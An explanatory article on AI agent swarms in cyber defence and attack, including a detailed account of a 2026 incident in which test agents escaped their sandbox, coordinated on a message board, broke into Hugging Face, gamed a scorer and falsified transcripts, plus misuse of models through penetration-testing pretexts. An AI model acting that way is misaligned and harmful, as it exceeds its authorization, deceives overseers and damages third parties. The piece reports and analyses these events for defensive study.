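# Using groups of AI agents to monitor software for exploits and withstand attacking agents

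## Exploits, software monitoring and AI agents

Defending software with groups of AI agents is a new branch of computer security. Language models with software tools search programs for flaws, read computer logs, and sometimes act against intruders without waiting for a person. People and conventional programs did this work long before language models existed. The agents use the same logs and have the same difficulty finding attacks, which are extremely rare among the recorded events.

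A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability can remain in a program for years without harming anyone until someone exploits it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it.

### An intrusion and the traces it leaves

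Suppose a company that sells machine parts runs a website where customers upload drawings. The upload page does not properly check one kind of file, and this vulnerability lets a visitor make the server run commands by sending a suitable file. An intruder finds the vulnerability by probing the site and writes an exploit, a small program that sends such a file.

Telemetry is the collective name for the records a system produces about its own activity, such as logins, commands and network connections. The probing already adds to it: the web server logs a run of odd requests, and the firewall notes the connections it refused. When the exploit works, the intruder has first access, and the web server starts a command program that it has never started before. A sensor on the machine records the new process and the command that launched it. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from several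 governments' cyber agencies, puts the records of such sensors at the top of its list of what to collect. (A SIEM, short for security information and event management, is the central platform where an organisation gathers and searches its security logs.)

On the server, the intruder finds a file containing the password to an account that maintenance staff use on several machines. The sensor may record the intruder reading the file. When the intruder uses the password, the company's central login server logs the password check and the digital ticket it issues for access to other machines.

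The next stage is lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine or account to others. The intruder uses the maintenance account to log in to the file server. This creates records of a successful login and a network connection between two of the company's own machines. Neither record is an error, and a maintenance engineer would leave the same ones. The only sign of the intruder may be that this account has never before connected from the web server, or never at three in the morning.

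Finally, the intruder copies the design files to a rented server abroad. The firewall logs the large outgoing transfer if someone has configured it to do so. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* recommends that organisations collect records of permitted outbound traffic but treats records of permitted inbound traffic as optional.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. In ATT&CK's terms (MITRE, 2023), the company has suffered initial access, credential access, lateral movement and exfiltration. The October 2026 edition for company networks lists 15 tactics (an intruder's aims), 227 techniques for achieving them, and 106 kinds of data in which a defender might see those techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

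Real intrusions leave many traces of some steps and few or none of others. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. After failing to get into several servers, the intruder found a misconfigured database at 3:42 a.m. and two minutes later was downloading files to the machine. From there the intruder scanned at least 250 outside computers and made 1,069 login attempts. Those attempts produced 1,069 of the roughly 1,100 alerts in the researchers' timeline. The timeline contains no alert for the database connection that let the intruder in.

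### Who watches, and with what

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that reads all this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. The first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates those that look serious, and the third does forensics and hunts for intruders the alerts missed. Most of the work is triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate and in what order. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of building an AI assistant for such a team, describes triage as monotonous and laborious, and links it to fatigue and to analysts quitting.

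Their sensors are programs on laptops and servers that record processes and files (endpoint detection and response, or EDR), and monitors that watch network traffic. The SIEM collects the important records, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or deviates from the baseline. Central copies also help when an intruder deletes the logs on a compromised machine. Many organisations add a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out prepared responses such as cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a password.

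None of this works without people to maintain it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers and so cannot see what happens on the other two. It also warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary use for an attack and cause an outage by isolating the user.

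In four years, the Illinois centre's network monitor produced 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. From 2020, software automatically blocked some of the offending addresses. Yang and colleagues found that about 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks and at least 27% from failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches something that has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps on purpose. The network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. These figures are not an industry average, because they come from one research institution with an unusually open network and leave out alerts from sensors on the machines.

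### Two jobs for a defending swarm

Before an attack, agents can look for vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them. At the machine-parts company, such an agent would read the code of the upload page and report the missing check. During an attack, agents can read telemetry and try to recognise the attack, for instance when the web server starts its strange new process. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, treats these two jobs as separate parts of security work, and their working conditions differ a great deal.

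Code doesn't change while an agent searches it for flaws, so the agent can read the same function ten times and test its suspicion on a copy of the program. TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency, works this way through code from more than 127,000 public repositories. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TitanCA* that by March 2026 the software's developers had confirmed and fixed 203 zero-days the project had found. An agent monitoring telemetry must handle data that keeps arriving and was partly written by the intruder, and it may have only minutes to make a useful decision. Monitoring remains necessary however good the search for flaws becomes, because no search finds every flaw and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need one.

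### Agents, coordinators and swarms

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. For example, an agent might receive an alert, query the SIEM, read the results, query again and then close the alert or pass it to a person. A chatbot that only explains a line in a log is not an agent.

In many systems, one agent, the coordinator (also called the "lead agent" or "orchestrator"), splits a task into parts and creates subagents to carry them out. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent swarm" only for this arrangement, in which the coordinator creates subagents as needed and they run in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "swarm" for a crowd of loosely connected agents that follow simple local rules, like ants, without a coordinator. In the broader sense, which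 covers both, a swarm is many AI agents whose actions are coordinated toward a shared goal, with or without a central coordinator. Swarms can attack as well as defend, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Monitoring agents are exposed to it because strangers, including any intruder, write much of the text these agents read, such as web requests, file names and email subject lines.

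### What many agents add to one

At the machine-parts company, a coordinator receives the alert about the strange process. It sends one subagent to the web logs, another to the login records of the maintenance account and a third to the firewall's list of outgoing transfers. Working in parallel, the subagents can check more records in less time. Each also has its own context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once, so the group can read more than a single agent could.

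Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that in web research, a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, and parallel work cut research time by up to 90%. The system used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's work) as an ordinary chat. Much of the gain may come simply from using more tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on a related browsing test.

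It is harder to show that specialisation improves results. *CORTEX* (2025) divides alert triage among an agent that picks the line of investigation, agents that fetch evidence and an agent that weighs it, and reports substantially fewer false positives than with a single agent. But such comparisons often change several things at once. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks web requests for data the user has no right to see. In a fairer test, the researchers merged its detecting and deciding agents into one, gave it the same information and got identical results. This is still weak evidence about specialisation, because fixed rules had resolved every incoming request before any model had to judge it.

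The best evidence is for having agents check each other's work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave five common single-agent methods 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them attack-related. Every method missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, including one that ran several investigations and took a majority vote. Asking an agent to review its own work made things worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers then built a group of four agents, in which one plans the investigation and commits to a proposed verdict, another runs the searches, an adversary challenges the verdict from a separate context, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. With the same underlying model as the single-agent methods, the group missed 3.1% of the attack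 alerts.

That is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, which are conspicuous signs of an intruder scanning a site. Only two alerts came from the later stage, when the intruder gained higher privileges, so the result provides little evidence about detecting quiet lateral movement.

Adding agents can also make results worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, holding tools and computing budget equal. Groups did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Groups of independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator that checked the work limited this to 4.4-fold. The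 coordinator is also a weak point, because Gao and colleagues found that models are better at assigning subtasks than at combining the answers. Investigating an intrusion involves both kinds of work, since searching five logs divides well among agents but deciding what the findings mean together does not.

### Why most alerts are false

Three measures describe a detector. Recall is the share of real attacks it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real. People often confuse the last two. When *CORTEX* cites false-positive rates "approaching 99%", it is describing precision, because the figure is the share of alerts that are false, and a detector that flagged 99% of harmless events would be useless.

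If a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day and 10 are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 9.9 of the malicious events on average. It will also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless events, or about 10,000. Its precision is therefore 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9), or about 0.1%, which means that about one alert in a thousand is real. Perfect recall would catch only 0.1 more malicious events a day, so a large improvement in precision would have to come from a lower false positive rate.

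| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | about 10 | 50% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small site with a million records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that people would then stop checking them. The calculation treats each record separately, but in practice one intrusion leaves several records, and a defender who can connect them doesn't need to catch them all.

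Benchmark results also depend on how common attacks are in the test. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of alerts were attacks. Their four-agent group wrongly escalated about 1.1% of the harmless alerts, so about 95% of its escalations were correct. At the Illinois centre, where real attacks make up 0.01% of alerts, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct escalations and 1,100 false ones per 100,000 alerts.

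How much a second agent helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents share, for example because they run on the same model. If two agents with the 1% detector's error rates make errors independently, and only events that both flag become alerts, the 10,000 daily false alerts fall to about 100 and recall falls from 99% to 98%. Nearly all 10,000 remain if both agents wrongly flag the same harmless events.

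## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This is the best-documented attack by a swarm of agents, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of it.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. On 27 July it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline of the attack's technical steps. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members wrote that report with a researcher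 from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit and prove it by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. The agents could still install software through a shared internal server running Artifactory, a commercial product that stores copies of software packages.

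Agents had been misusing that server since the spring. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were exploiting a vulnerability in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. OpenAI noticed something wrong four times between then and the end of the incident.

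| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
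| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's access rights | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The likely reason is that an agent in a hacking test is expected to behave like a hacker, so the test offered an innocent explanation for an alert about scanning, similar to the benign triggers behind half the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre.

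The response on 5 July was firmer, but it treated the problem as a broken server. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered that they were talking to each other. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the agents had learned. The research model behind most of the later attack had trained during the weeks when the old board was open, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new board that afternoon.

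*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### From a message board to Hugging Face's servers

The most important board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by putting a message in the name of a folder on the shared server. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents there within three hours.

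On 9 July agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet without a password. This gave them a convenient base outside OpenAI, though they did not compromise Modal's own platform. The next morning one agent found working access keys to Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 keys, while METR counts two.

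At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a doctored dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own internal files, including production passwords. Another agent reproduced the trick and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At 16:07 the agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. OpenAI found that agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

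Ordinary mistakes made much of this possible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT firm's summary of the 27 July timeline, highlights a shared account that had mistakenly been given full administrator rights. One stolen credential for that account gave access to several clusters at once. OpenAI describes a narrower intrusion, in which the agents gained administrator-level access to one cluster and created a privileged process in another.

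At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know which. No defender is known to have caused this stoppage, which was the swarm's biggest setback. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July.

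Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models, datasets or published software. noze reports that customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected, and that the agents are confirmed to have reached five datasets, all holding solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents from another internal OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server, and used them to regain administrator control. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. Before responders began stopping the test at 17:37, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and had taken full control of an underlying machine. This intrusion was separate from the one at Hugging Face, but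 investigating it led OpenAI to a store of stolen Hugging Face keys. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI discovered its role through this exchange and told the public on 21 July.

### How the swarm organised itself

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Agents new to the board often understood terse, cryptic messages at once. METR suspects this was because the sender and reader were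 copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Several agents became coordinators without being appointed. The agent that started the board was running low on its budget, so it compiled its notes and passed them to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work. During its active periods, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Recipients passed parts of their work on to others, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes", each with its own specialists.

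The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared resource, put changes to it on hold, or veto a plan. These rules worked inconsistently. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. METR counted 429 signed messages and found at least one agent that acted on a signature without checking it.

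Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. For example, to find out how OpenAI scored the test, an agent could leave a small program running that would send information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The agent gained nothing from this, and a fault in the program could ruin its result. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that was urged to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent tried to force its environment to restart and never came back, and the others warned against trying it again.

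According to METR, the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. The group looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Why the agents attacked

Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets have a real vulnerability that can't be exploited. By OpenAI's count, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), across many attempts. These tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

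Within hours of the board's founding, its members had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check each agent's record to see whether it had obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI was not running that check. According to METR, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they looked for clues about the scorer they expected, which they hoped to find in private records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face.

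OpenAI describes the motive as stealing solutions, while METR puts more emphasis on the agents' interest in the scorer. METR's analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or earlier runs in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or runs for about 30%. METR's staff did not have time to check these labels, and an agent could want the record of an earlier run either to learn about the scorer or to find a solution. Still, METR's account is more convincing, because many of the agents were already sure that their task had no solution.

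The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one reasoned. Another justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. Agents occasionally acted on scruples. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

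OpenAI says its customers' agents run under tighter conditions. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software for its coding product reduced agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. These are OpenAI's own results, from a test it designed after the attack.

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its telemetry, and says it discovered the compromise by correlating the signals that the model picked out.

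To find out what the intruder had done, the company then ran analysis agents over the full log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, extracted traces that could identify it elsewhere and tried to separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

The logs were hard to interpret as well as large. noze reports about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on 11 July, and says the swarm had encoded much of its traffic. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding it. The logs also contained a lot of accidental misinformation. SANS, a security training organisation, describes events full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, the tools intruders use to hide. SANS concludes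 that rebuilding machines from clean copies is safer than relying on a reconstructed attack path that may be partly false. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines it knew the swarm had compromised.

Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The work required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

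Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it does not regard the problem as an argument against safety filters. METR's investigators also ran into this kind of filter when they analysed the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could proceed only because OpenAI switched the filter off for them, and few defenders have that kind of access.

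### Why detection came after deep access

The swarm had nearly 58 hours between the first stolen file on 11 July and the last recorded action on 13 July. Hugging Face's two publications give explanations for the delay that seem to conflict. The 16 July disclosure presents correlating signals as a success. According to noze's summary of the 27 July timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity and the signals were not connected while it was running. Both accounts can be true if the triage system or its operators connected the signals only late in the attack.

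The timing of the attack probably contributed, since 11 and 12 July were a weekend. One of the company's first changes was to ensure that serious alerts page a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

The individual signals were also weak. SANS notes that the early probing consisted of low-confidence events, each below the threshold for escalation. Later the agents used valid credentials to move between machines, and exchanged commands and results through well-known public websites that a reputation filter would not block. A person could have used all the same weaknesses, but the swarm used them faster. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

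Another reason is that neither company could see the whole attack. Hugging Face had the traces of the intrusion, but the agents' discussion of it was on OpenAI's server. Agents posted live Hugging Face production credentials there at 05:04 on 11 July, eleven hours before the swarm ran its first command on Hugging Face's systems. Anyone at OpenAI who read the posts that morning could have warned Hugging Face.

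OpenAI already had a method that might have caught the attack. It used models to monitor the chains of thought, or written reasoning, of other models, but it had concentrated on agents writing code inside the company rather than on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight and gives no false positive rate.

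A change in procedure may matter as much as the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the test continued by default. OpenAI is also adding separate layers of network isolation and plans to have its own agents attack its defences continuously.

### Falsified transcripts

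A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results during one run. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked hard to falsify them. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96, or roughly 7%, misrepresented what had happened in places. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR believes the true share is somewhat higher, since its search missed at least one agent known to have falsified its transcript, and it cannot rule out subtler falsification. It found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July. Agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems after that date, but METR did not study that period.

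OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the false entries METR found were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one it gave METR, but neither organisation says so. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Unless OpenAI shows which record its monitors use, the false entries deserve more weight than its assurance.

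Supervisors therefore need to check an agent's transcript against telemetry the agent cannot reach, such as network logs kept on another machine. The agents' written reasoning was more dependable in this case. METR searched for agents that planned to disguise their chain of thought and found none, possibly because the agents assumed the scorer would not read it.

### How far to trust the investigation

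OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These limits excluded the warnings in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of those subjects.

OpenAI also supplied the data. METR's team spent six days at the company over three visits. For the first two, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search, which raised coverage to a little over 90%. The team discovered the successful falsification during that visit.

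The investigation can be criticized because OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, chose the scope, provided the evidence, commented on drafts and could remove any information that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR says that it stands by its substantive conclusions, that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that it has marked any place where a redaction affected something important. These assurances are somewhat credible because METR published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, but they do not show what a team free to choose its own questions would have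 found.

Another weakness is that METR had AI agents read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. METR saw no sign that its agents were lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. Hugging Face used a similar method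 with a different model, and its disclosure gives no error rate.

Finally, this swarm was trying to fool an automated scorer, not a security team. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. They left tens of thousands of messages on a server owned by the company testing them, and agents in the earlier June test had attracted attention by overloading it. Attackers who want to stay hidden would have reason to be quieter. OpenAI expects criminals and other hostile groups to build swarms for more sophisticated attacks on chosen targets.

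## How criminals and states use groups of attacking agents

Spies and criminals had been directing groups of agents at chosen victims since at least September 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered. People still do some of the work in these attacks, but it is often hard to tell how much, because outsiders usually see only the attacker's server, the victim's machines or the model provider's records.

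### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The group had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give models access to outside software. It split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a machine or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences with permission. Real testers do the same jobs every day, so each job looked innocent. These were distributed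 attacks, meaning attacks divided among agents, sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless alone.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scanning to exploitation or which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

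Anthropic runs Claude and can see what an account does over time, so the campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over about ten days, investigators joined evidence from separate sessions, banned accounts as they identified them and warned affected organisations. None of the victims could have joined this evidence, because each saw only the part of the campaign aimed at itself.

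Anthropic has unusually direct evidence about the agents because it holds the records of what they were asked to do and what they did. But it did not publish the technical details, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same group in their own logs.

### Google's cases

Google sees attackers through its Gemini models, its tracking of hacking groups, and Mandiant, a firm it owns that investigates break-ins for victims. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had a working exploit for a zero-day in a popular web-based administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, which may have prevented a planned mass attack.

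Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It inferred this from the exploit's code, which contained many teaching-style comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These features are reasonable evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

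In a clearer example from the same report, a suspected China-linked group used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike's agent kept a lasting record of what it had learned about the target and switched between scanning tools based on its own reasoning. Strix, which runs several agents, looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real. Google suggests that this combination needs little human oversight, but that is a judgement about how the tools are developing. The case also concerns the search for a way in, not a completed theft.

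The best-known case came in Google's September report. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how a criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for stealing other people's credentials. The attacker needed an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The agents ran the scans, fixed problems and switched network addresses without an operator. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the campaign took under six hours to plan, build and carry out, and compromised thousands of credentials.

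This account comes from Mandiant's investigation of a real intrusion. The six hours probably leave out some human work, because the instructions that drove the scanning were "preconfigured", which suggests that the attacker had prepared them earlier. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so the next target would have seen what seemed to be traffic from a legitimate organisation.

In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack against a real target. It did report that a China-linked group had tried to design an automated attack framework with Gemini, but the group was still building it when Google disabled its accounts and other assets. By mid-November, Google had reported a fully automated attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the Russian-speaking hackers used a system Google calls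 exploit_agent, which succeeded on its own but left noisy traces. "Fully automated" can only describe the attack once it was under way, since the hackers still had to obtain the system and start it.

### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Software that uses agents to automate this works just as well without permission. The most widely reported example is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026.

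*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, explains how the ARTEX framework works. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, a store of linked facts. If one worker finds a password, the planner can assign another worker to use it. The operator has relatively little to do once the attack has started.

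In November, the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework. According to the summary in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026), attackers had used the framework since at least August, and some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available.

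ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one. Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. These models are cheap and comply without observable resistance when the user describes the work as penetration testing, the same pretext that the spies used with Claude in 2025. SiliconANGLE reports suspected activity by another China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where Anthropic's way of finding a campaign would not work because no model provider could watch the prompts.

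In *Inside ARTEX* (2026), the security company Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the agent framework ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Some installations may belong to legitimate testers, and a scan cannot find those behind firewalls, so this is not a count of attackers. Check Point also looked inside attackers' control consoles and found that they could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little involvement.

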